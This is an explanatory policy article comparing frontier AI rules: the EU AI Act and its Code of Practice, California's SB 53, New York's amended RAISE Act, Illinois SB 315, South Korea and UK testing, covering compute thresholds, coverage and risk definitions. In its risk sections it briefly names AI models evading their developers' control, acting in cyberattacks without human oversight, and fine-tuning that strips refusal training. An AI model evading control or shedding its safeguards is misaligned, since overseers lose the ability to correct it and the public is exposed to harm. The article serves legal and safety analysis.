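# Frontier AI rules compared: the EU's general-purpose model obligations, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and other regimes

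## Which regimes are being compared, and what does each rest on?

Frontier AI rules are the laws, codes and agreements that governments use to limit the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They apply mainly to developers, the companies that train the models, and much less to the businesses and people who use them. They address severe harms, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The European Union, South Korea and the American states of California, New York and Illinois have passed such statutes. The United Kingdom has not, and its government tests models by agreement with the companies.

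A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most risk management of this sort was still voluntary when the report appeared in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of it into law. The American statutes in particular require a practice that the leading companies had already adopted.

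### Frontier models and training compute

A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as drafting contracts, fixing computer programs and answering chemistry questions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. "Near the limit" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know whether the law applies to it. Lawmakers therefore settled on a numerical measure, the amount of computation used in training.

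Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of weights, and adjusting them repeatedly takes a lot of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the three states set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. A chip that performed 10^15 operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. Few companies can pay for that much computing, so the threshold suits legislators who want to leave small firms alone.

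Compute loosely tracks capability. Bengio and colleagues report that more computing power in initial training continues to improve models, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains the 10^25 threshold as a way to capture the most advanced ones. A company can also count compute, and largely predict it before training, when it cannot yet test the model's capabilities. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. In that review, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

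*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, traces the figure to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order is no longer in force, but most state bills still use its threshold as their reference point, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark when drafting their own chapter on general-purpose models.

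Compute is probably becoming a worse proxy. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. The state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two forms of further training, towards the total, but not the computation a model uses to answer its users. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without moving closer to the threshold.

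EU law has some protection against this because compute there only creates a presumption. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Recital 111 also calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with capability benchmarks. The three states' laws, by contrast, use the compute threshold itself as the definition.

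### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national laws to carry it out. Most of it covers particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or medical devices, but Chapter V covers general-purpose models themselves. Article 51 sets out which models count as having systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable ones, and Article 52 sets the procedure for classifying them. Article 53 places baseline duties on all providers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation and a copyright policy. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

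Article 55 contains the main safety duties. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The rules for classifying models as having systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *Article 51*, an annotated copy of the provision on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

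These duties are short and general. The words "assess and mitigate" do not specify how many tests to run, who should run them or when the remaining risk is low enough. According to CSIS, the legislators kept the wording broad on purpose because the technology was young, and relied on a code of practice to supply the detail. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets out measures for models with systemic risk, and the companies that sign it commit to them.

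The AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the Code. Articles 53 and 55 allow a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that it meets its obligations, though adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign has the same duties to evaluate, mitigate, report and secure, but must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

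How voluntary the Code is in practice has been disputed. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will judge whether a non-signatory's alternative is adequate, and the Code will probably influence that judgment. According to CSIS, industry objected during the drafting that the Code's provisions on outside evaluators went further than the Act, which does not require external evaluation. The complaint has some force, because a company that thinks a measure excessive can refuse to sign but must then build and defend a substitute.

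### California: SB 1047, the veto and SB 53

California's SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. SB 1047 would have placed duties on model developers, the operators of the computing clusters where they train, and auditors. It also included an obligation concerning the full shutdown of a model, which critics called a kill switch. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He said a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

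Newsom then convened an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report focused on transparency and also favoured third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to implement the report's recommendations. A California State Assembly analysis called the bill much narrower than its predecessor and its approach "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

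SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write their own safety rules and follow them. Each must publish a safety framework that covers ten listed topics. The law does not specify how safe a model must be or which tests it must pass, but the Attorney General can sue a developer that violates its own framework.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this design. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong methods, while delay leaves the public exposed, so the law should begin by generating evidence. The state trusts the companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design the safeguards, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* is not a neutral assessment, since one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group behind the California Report.

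The statute looks weak on the "verify" half. State officials receive incident reports and summaries of certain risk assessments, but SB 53 gives no agency the power to inspect a model or order a test. The Carnegie report concludes that California will need to strengthen its system of evaluation.

SB 53 also does not seem to answer the objection in Newsom's veto. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in how demanding its obligations are, and it still selects models by compute. It reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues, so those duties apply to fewer developers than they would under a compute test alone. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

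### New York: the RAISE Act and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. In New York, a governor can agree changes with lawmakers before signing a bill, and lawmakers then pass those changes as a "chapter amendment" in the following session. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

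The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article in full and replaces it with a new one, much of which matches SB 53 word for word. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York adds a regulator, an office for AI oversight within the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). Large frontier developers must register with it and pay its costs. The office can make rules, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements where these would serve safety and transparency. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives reports under SB 53, has no comparable general power to make rules. The RAISE Act's requirements may therefore become stricter without new legislation.

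Many comparisons still in circulation are out of date because they rely on New York's original text. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's account of the two versions, makes them easy to recognise. The original covered models that had cost more than $100 million in compute. It was built around "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. It required a "safety and security protocol" and an annual independent audit, and it prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature dropped all of this from the amended Act, so an article that credits New York with an audit requirement or a ban on unsafe deployment is describing the original version.

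### Illinois: SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois General Assembly, *Public Act 104-0538*), on 6 July 2026, after the House had passed it unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law on the same template, with a few additions. The most important addition is that large frontier developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. California's lawmakers removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's dropped theirs when they rewrote the RAISE Act. The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not apply until 1 January 2028.

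OpenAI endorsed the bill and, according to a law-firm commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, said the three states were beginning to create a de facto national framework. That framework depends on there being no federal one. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court. The law firm Cooley advised developers in spring 2026 that the state laws stay in force until Congress or the courts act. Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

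### South Korea and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a national statute that the National Assembly passed in December 2024. It took effect on 22 January 2026, under the Ministry of Science and ICT. It governs AI as a whole in a single law, which promotes the domestic industry, regulates high-impact uses, requires labels on AI-generated material and sets safety duties for models above a compute threshold set by presidential decree. Frontier safety is a small part of the Act but the entire subject of the American state laws.

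The United Kingdom relies on the technical expertise of its AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. AISI's staff test models by agreement with the developers, sometimes before release. The US federal government has a similar arrangement through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. An executive order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary framework for early government access to models. AISI can examine models directly but has no power to compel developers, whereas California has legal power over developers but sees mainly documents about their models.

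### Statutes, codes and voluntary arrangements

The legal form of a regime affects what happens when a developer refuses to cooperate. A statute binds the company whether or not it agrees, and a public authority can seek a penalty. A code like the EU's does not bind companies that haven't signed it, but the statute behind it does, so a company that refuses to sign must show in another way that it complies with the statute. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can withhold its next model from the testers or disregard their findings without breaking any law. Its reasons to take part are practical: useful results, good relations with the government, and perhaps the hope that cooperation will make legislation seem unnecessary.

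| Regime | Legal force | Effective date | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51–55 | Binding EU regulation | 2 August 2025 | AI Office of the European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the AI Act | Published July 2025 | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Binding state statute | 1 January 2026 | OES receives reports; Attorney General enforces |
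| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Binding state statute | 1 January 2027 | DFS office; Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding state statute | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Binding national statute | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
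| UK testing by agreement | Voluntary | Since 2023 | AISI, without powers of enforcement |

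## Which models and developers does each regime cover?

The EU regulates companies of any size based on the models they put on the European market. California, New York and Illinois also start from the model, but they impose the heavier duties only on developers with large revenues. A small company with a very large model therefore has much heavier duties in the EU than in California. The reverse may be true for a high-revenue company that uses its model only internally.

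### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act's duties apply to models well below the frontier. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The compute figure is only indicative, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

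The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model then counts as one with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Because providers reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking compute, since later training can push the total above it.

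The provider can contest the presumption in the same notification, usually by showing, with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep managing. The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while an objection is pending, and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's argument.

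The standard for "most advanced" changes over time, since the Commission does not tie it to a fixed level of capability. The Commission will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model was trained with just over 10^25 FLOP should therefore find the presumption easier to rebut as competitors train larger models.

The Commission can designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. They include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the types of input and output, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' summary, *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

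The EU rules apply regardless of a provider's revenue. A provider can be a company, an individual or a public authority, and can charge for the model or give it away. Providers that release a general-purpose model under an open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties, unless it is a model with systemic risk. For models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

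### The states' two thresholds

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies the 10^26 threshold to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data sets, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, if it has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. It need not have finished or released the model. Illinois also covers a person who "initiates the training", but its definition doesn't mention intended compute, so a developer's status partway through a run is a little less certain.

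A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The revenue need not come from AI or from customers in the state, so a frontier developer with no sales of its own is large if it is owned by a retailer with revenue above the threshold. An independent developer with little revenue does not count as large, even if it has raised billions from investors.

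| Duty | Who owes it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when deploying a model | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Allow safety staff to report dangers, and inform them of their rights | Every frontier developer | California, Illinois |
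| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | All three states; Illinois from 2028 |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | California, Illinois |
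| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | New York, Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois, from 2028 |

Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties than the table suggests. Their transparency report covers items such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and does not have to discuss the model's risks. The main civil-penalty clause in each of the three statutes applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face that penalty.

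### Later training and other companies' models

The state laws count later training together with the original run, so a model can cross the threshold in stages. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, though neither stage would have been enough alone.

The European Commission also treats everything a provider does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model, so a company cannot escape its obligations by renaming an updated version. The Commission takes this approach because techniques such as distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and merging the weights of several models make it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

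The Commission treats a company that modifies another's model as the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Thousands of businesses fine-tune models they did not train, and it would make little sense to treat each of them as a frontier laboratory. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original model. A company that exceeds this threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification. The Commission concedes that few modifications are currently this large and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

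If the modifier cannot reasonably find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission substitutes one third of the relevant legal threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Oddly, a modifier of a very large model therefore becomes responsible for its own version at a lower amount of compute if it cannot estimate the original figure than if it can.

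One third of the original compute is also a crude measure of danger. Fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the original compute can remove much of a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The Commission could treat that as a significant change in systemic risk under the written test, but it falls well below the numerical indicator, so responsibility would probably stay with the original provider. The Commission justifies shifting responsibility for large modifications on the ground that the original provider could not have foreseen their effects, but the removal of refusals from an open model is easy to foresee.

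California and New York set a higher threshold for covering companies that modify existing models. Both define a frontier developer by the computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use", so on the most natural reading, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model is covered only if its own contribution exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The vetoed SB 1047 would have set a lower threshold, covering models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047*.

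Illinois law is less clear about fine-tuners. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of such a model, and that definition counts compute from the original training run. A regulator could argue that a fine-tuner trains a frontier model even if another company supplied nearly all the compute. An earlier amendment expressly addressed modified and derivative versions, testing whether the person met the definition for that particular version, but the enacted definition has no such sentence. A court would probably follow the California reading, since it would be strange for every business that adapted a large open model to become a frontier developer, though the wording leaves room for dispute.

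Distillation is the larger gap in the state laws. A company can use a frontier model's answers to train a much smaller model that performs many of the same tasks. An early New York State Senate text of the RAISE bill defined this technique, but the final Act and the other two statutes do not mention it. Their counting rules include the compute used to train and modify a model, but do not expressly address the compute used for a separate model whose answers it was trained on. A distilled model could therefore have much of a frontier model's ability while staying below 10^26 FLOP.

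### Territorial reach and internal use

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Offering the model through an online interface, a download or a chatbot counts as placing it on the market. A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the European Commission regards that company as the model's provider.

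Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the RAISE Act covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York. A company with no office in New York can meet this condition by serving customers there. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a commentary from a firm that tracks state legislation, suggests that this geographical limit may help the Act withstand legal challenges.

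SB 53 has no such clause. Its definitions cover anyone who trains a frontier model, and courts would have to decide how much connection a developer must have with California before the state can enforce the law against it. This matters little for companies with headquarters or many customers in California, but a foreign developer with neither would have a serious argument that the law does not reach it. Illinois uses wording like New York's, but only for the duty to file a disclosure statement. The rest of its Act has no express territorial limit.

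The state laws are stronger where a company uses a model internally before releasing it, or never releases it. A developer comes under these laws by training the model. Its safety framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, and its incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Only the transparency report is not required until deployment, which means making the model available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, and Illinois also excludes access for research.

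The EU definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this exclusion in two ways. If a company intends to sell a model, the Commission counts the model's life from the start of the main training run and expects risk management throughout. It also treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that ran customers' loan applications through its own model would probably meet that test, but a laboratory that used a model only to help design its successor probably would not, even though the successor might one day be a product.

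### Universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, but not universities elsewhere whose models operate in New York. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

California and Illinois have no exemption for universities. Few, if any, universities could pay for 10^26 FLOP, but one that did might count as a large frontier developer, since tuition, grants and hospital income can exceed $500 million a year. In the EU, the general exclusion for research before a model reaches the market also covers universities. Placing a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, so a purely academic release may fall outside the Act. A free release can still be commercial, because the definition covers supply without payment.

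### Four developers

A company with $5 billion in revenue might sell access in Europe and the United States to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In the EU, it would have to notify the Commission and carry out the systemic-risk duties, unless it showed that its model was no longer among the most advanced. It would have no duties under the three state laws, because its model is below their compute threshold and their $500 million revenue test applies only to companies that have passed the compute test. To reach the threshold, it would need to train the same model with another 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

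Suppose an independent start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $100 million a year. If it sells in the EU, it has the same duties as a company with fifty times its revenue. Under the state laws, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and in California and Illinois it must respect the rights of its safety staff. No state requires it to write a safety framework. That could change if a large technology company bought control of it, because the buyer's revenue would then be counted with its own.

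A large developer with a 5 × 10^26 FLOP model that only its own engineers use is in nearly the opposite position. California requires a framework that covers the model, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use, and incident reports, but no transparency report. New York requires the same if the company develops or operates the model partly in the state, and having engineers work with it from a Manhattan office would probably be enough. Illinois will require a framework and an audit from 2028, although the company's connection to the state may be open to dispute. Under EU law, the company has no duties for this model while the model is used only for research, but it acquires duties if the model becomes essential to a service the company offers in Europe.

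The last case is a firm that downloads an open model, trained by someone else with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24. The EU indicator is one third of the original compute, or about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so by that measure the firm does not become the model's provider. If the firm could not find out or estimate the original figure, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 would apply, and the same fine-tuning would make it the provider of a model with systemic risk. In both cases, the firm is not a frontier developer under California's or New York's law. If it used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning, it would exceed the EU indicator but still fall outside both state laws.

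### Whether compute is still a good test

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but defends it as the most suitable measure at present, mainly because it is practical. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which a provider can estimate fairly easily. A capability test would more directly measure what legislators care about, but its result depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the capability.

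Outsiders have trouble checking which models cross the compute thresholds. The states don't require transparency reports to disclose training compute, and EU providers send their figures to the Commission through a confidential platform. Published counts of models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP therefore rest partly on guesses about hardware, training time and model size. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should make the European count more reliable. New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but these will list companies rather than models and will leave out smaller developers.

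As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are nowhere near the frontier. It also misses models that match the ability of covered ones with less compute. Better training methods make such models more common, and distillation adds to the problem. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models covered unnecessarily, but it would also miss more of the capable ones.

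People also disagree about what the threshold is for. The EU's test is whether a model is among the most advanced, and California's yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027, is meant to keep its definition of a frontier model in step with the most advanced models. Both treat danger as relative, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon remains dangerous when a better one appears. A relative test makes sense for early warning, since new dangers will probably show up first in the most capable models. It makes much less sense for controlling a danger that has already appeared, because cheaper models will later acquire the same ability and the rules will no longer cover them.

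The EU can correct mistakes more easily, because the Commission can reclassify individual models and change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then enact. The state laws offer more certainty, since a company with accurate figures can tell whether it is covered without waiting for an official's judgement.

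The revenue test is harder to justify than the compute test. The California Legislature says it aims to reach "well-resourced frontier developers", but revenue is a poor measure of resources in an industry where companies can spend investors' money for years before they sell much. The early New York State Senate bill used a spending test instead, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, including at least one that cost more than $5 million. The start-up with the 2 × 10^26 FLOP model would probably have met that test, and a state would have had a reason to ask for its safety framework.

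## What harms must a developer guard against?

A company's safety framework has to address the harms that fall under the law's definition of risk, and can usually leave out the rest. The three American states all use the concept of catastrophic risk, which requires a minimum amount of harm and a cause from a short list. The EU's concept, systemic risk, has no minimum and covers many more kinds of harm.

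### Catastrophic risk in the state laws

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough.

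A developer has to consider the harms that could come from developing, storing, using or deploying its model. These include harms from thieves copying the model from its servers, from accidents during internal use, and from what customers might do with it.

Property can be tangible or intangible, so it probably includes destroyed data and stolen cryptocurrency. A fall in share value does not count, however large. The statute doesn't specify whether lost business counts, though in many disasters it costs more than physical damage.

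The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These routes are narrower than they look, because the list of weapons omits conventional explosives and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The statute doesn't require the overseer to be well-meaning, so an attack on a hospital network seems to fall outside the cyberattack route if a criminal gang directs the model step by step. The attack is more likely to be covered if the gang starts the model and leaves it to work alone.

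Accidents are also hard to fit into the statute's definition. Murder normally requires a state of mind as well as an act, and the statute doesn't explain how a court should find that state of mind in a model. Negligent killing is not on the list. If a model running a chemical plant made an error that killed 60 workers, the accident would probably count only if the model had evaded someone's control. This is odd, because the California Legislature's findings mention malfunctions as a source of catastrophic risk.

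A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being the only cause, or even the main one. A group making a biological weapon also needs money, equipment and people. The statute leaves open how much help is material, but if the group would have succeeded almost as quickly without the model, its contribution would be hard to call material.

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. One exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which adds little to the main test. Another covers lawful activity of the federal government, but not of state or foreign governments. The most important covers information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot, which prevents one company's release of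 a dangerous model from excusing all the others.

According to the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill added the exclusions for public information, lost equity and lawful federal activity, and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk. The definition also became broader in one respect, because the casualty threshold fell. An earlier Assembly analysis put the threshold at more than 100 deaths, about twice the final figure.

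New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk, so the three states can be treated as one for this part of the comparison. The law firm Morrison Foerster concludes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the amended RAISE Act and SB 53 share one definition, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois version "virtually identical" to both. The figures, routes and exclusions in the enacted Illinois text match California's in substance. New York also disregards lost equity, as did the Illinois bill when it left the Senate.

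### Critical harm in the original RAISE Act

The original RAISE Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That definition mattered more than its replacement, "catastrophic risk", because it helped determine whether a company could release a model at all. The amended Act requires a company to explain how it handles catastrophic risk and then do what it said.

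Governor Hochul opened negotiations over the bill with a text almost identical to SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState says she reportedly threatened a veto unless legislators accepted California's text. They won back several New York provisions, but the definition of harm came from California. The term "critical harm" was probably dropped as part of this wider bargain, rather than because anyone objected to the figure of 100.

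The new definition is wider in one respect, since 51 casualties are now enough to meet it. Supporters of the original Act might reasonably think this doesn't make up for losing the ban on unsafe deployment.

### Systemic risk in the EU

A risk counts as systemic under Article 3(65) of the AI Act if it is "specific to" a general-purpose model's high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build on a model. The definition contains no figures.

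The phrase "specific to" is the main limit in this definition. On a strict reading, a harm that much weaker models cause just as easily is not systemic, even if it is serious and widespread. The definition leaves much to judgement, though the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice adds some detail.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lists four specified risks. Signatories must always assess these, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Three of them have rough equivalents in the state laws, which also require a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage.

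| Specified risk | What the Code includes | Nearest route in the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to acquire or more destructive | Expert-level help in making or releasing such a weapon |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evading the control of its developer or user |
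| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None |

The difference over cyberattacks probably matters most in practice. The Code's test is whether a model makes attackers more capable, for instance by finding vulnerabilities or writing the programs that exploit them, whether or not a person supervises the work. A company that sells a model to the public has at least as much reason to worry about skilled criminals using it as about the model attacking someone on its own.

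Signatories to the Code of Practice must also look for systemic risks beyond these four. A company starts by listing possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. It must draw on a long set of examples, which includes major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to public mental health, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The examples also cover risks to the environment and "non-human welfare". The company must consider outside research, what it knows about its own and similar models, past incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office.

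The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities or number of users, develops faster than people can respond, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or could be caused by only a few people. Risks can come from a model's abilities, its tendencies (such as discriminatory bias or making up facts), or its circumstances (such as weak security or access to physical equipment). Next, the company decides which risks are systemic and develops scenarios for how each might happen.

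The process leaves the provider a lot of discretion. Suppose a provider finds that some users become emotionally dependent on its model. The Code names public mental health as an area to consider, and the effect could be large and slow to reverse if the model has hundreds of millions of users. The provider could still argue that people also become attached to much simpler chatbots, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Two careful providers could reach different conclusions, and the AI Office would have to decide whether both were acceptable.

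A provider that has not signed the Code doesn't have to follow this procedure, but it would have trouble defending an assessment that omitted one of the four specified risks without a good explanation.

### Four invented cases

The laws define risks rather than past events, so each of these cases is best read as something a developer foresees before releasing a model.

If a group followed a frontier model's expert advice to make a nerve agent and killed 60 people with it in a railway station, the case would fall under the definition of catastrophic risk in all three states, because the model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon and more than 50 people died in one incident. The developer's best defence would be that the same advice was available in a published book. Under the original RAISE Act, 60 deaths would not have been enough for critical harm unless at least 40 other people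 had been seriously injured. The Code covers the case as a specified risk, and would do so even if the expected number of deaths were six.

If the group makes a conventional bomb instead, the state laws don't cover the harm, even if the model's advice was just as useful and just as many people die. A signatory of the Code would have to consider the danger as a risk to public security, but it is not one of the four risks that the Code always treats as systemic.

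Suppose a model acting without supervision breaks into an electricity company's control system and cuts off a city's power for two days, causing $300 million in losses but no deaths. The incident fits the state laws' cyberattack category, but the losses are less than a third of the minimum those laws set. The Code mentions attacks on critical infrastructure, so a signatory would have to assess this one as cyber offence.

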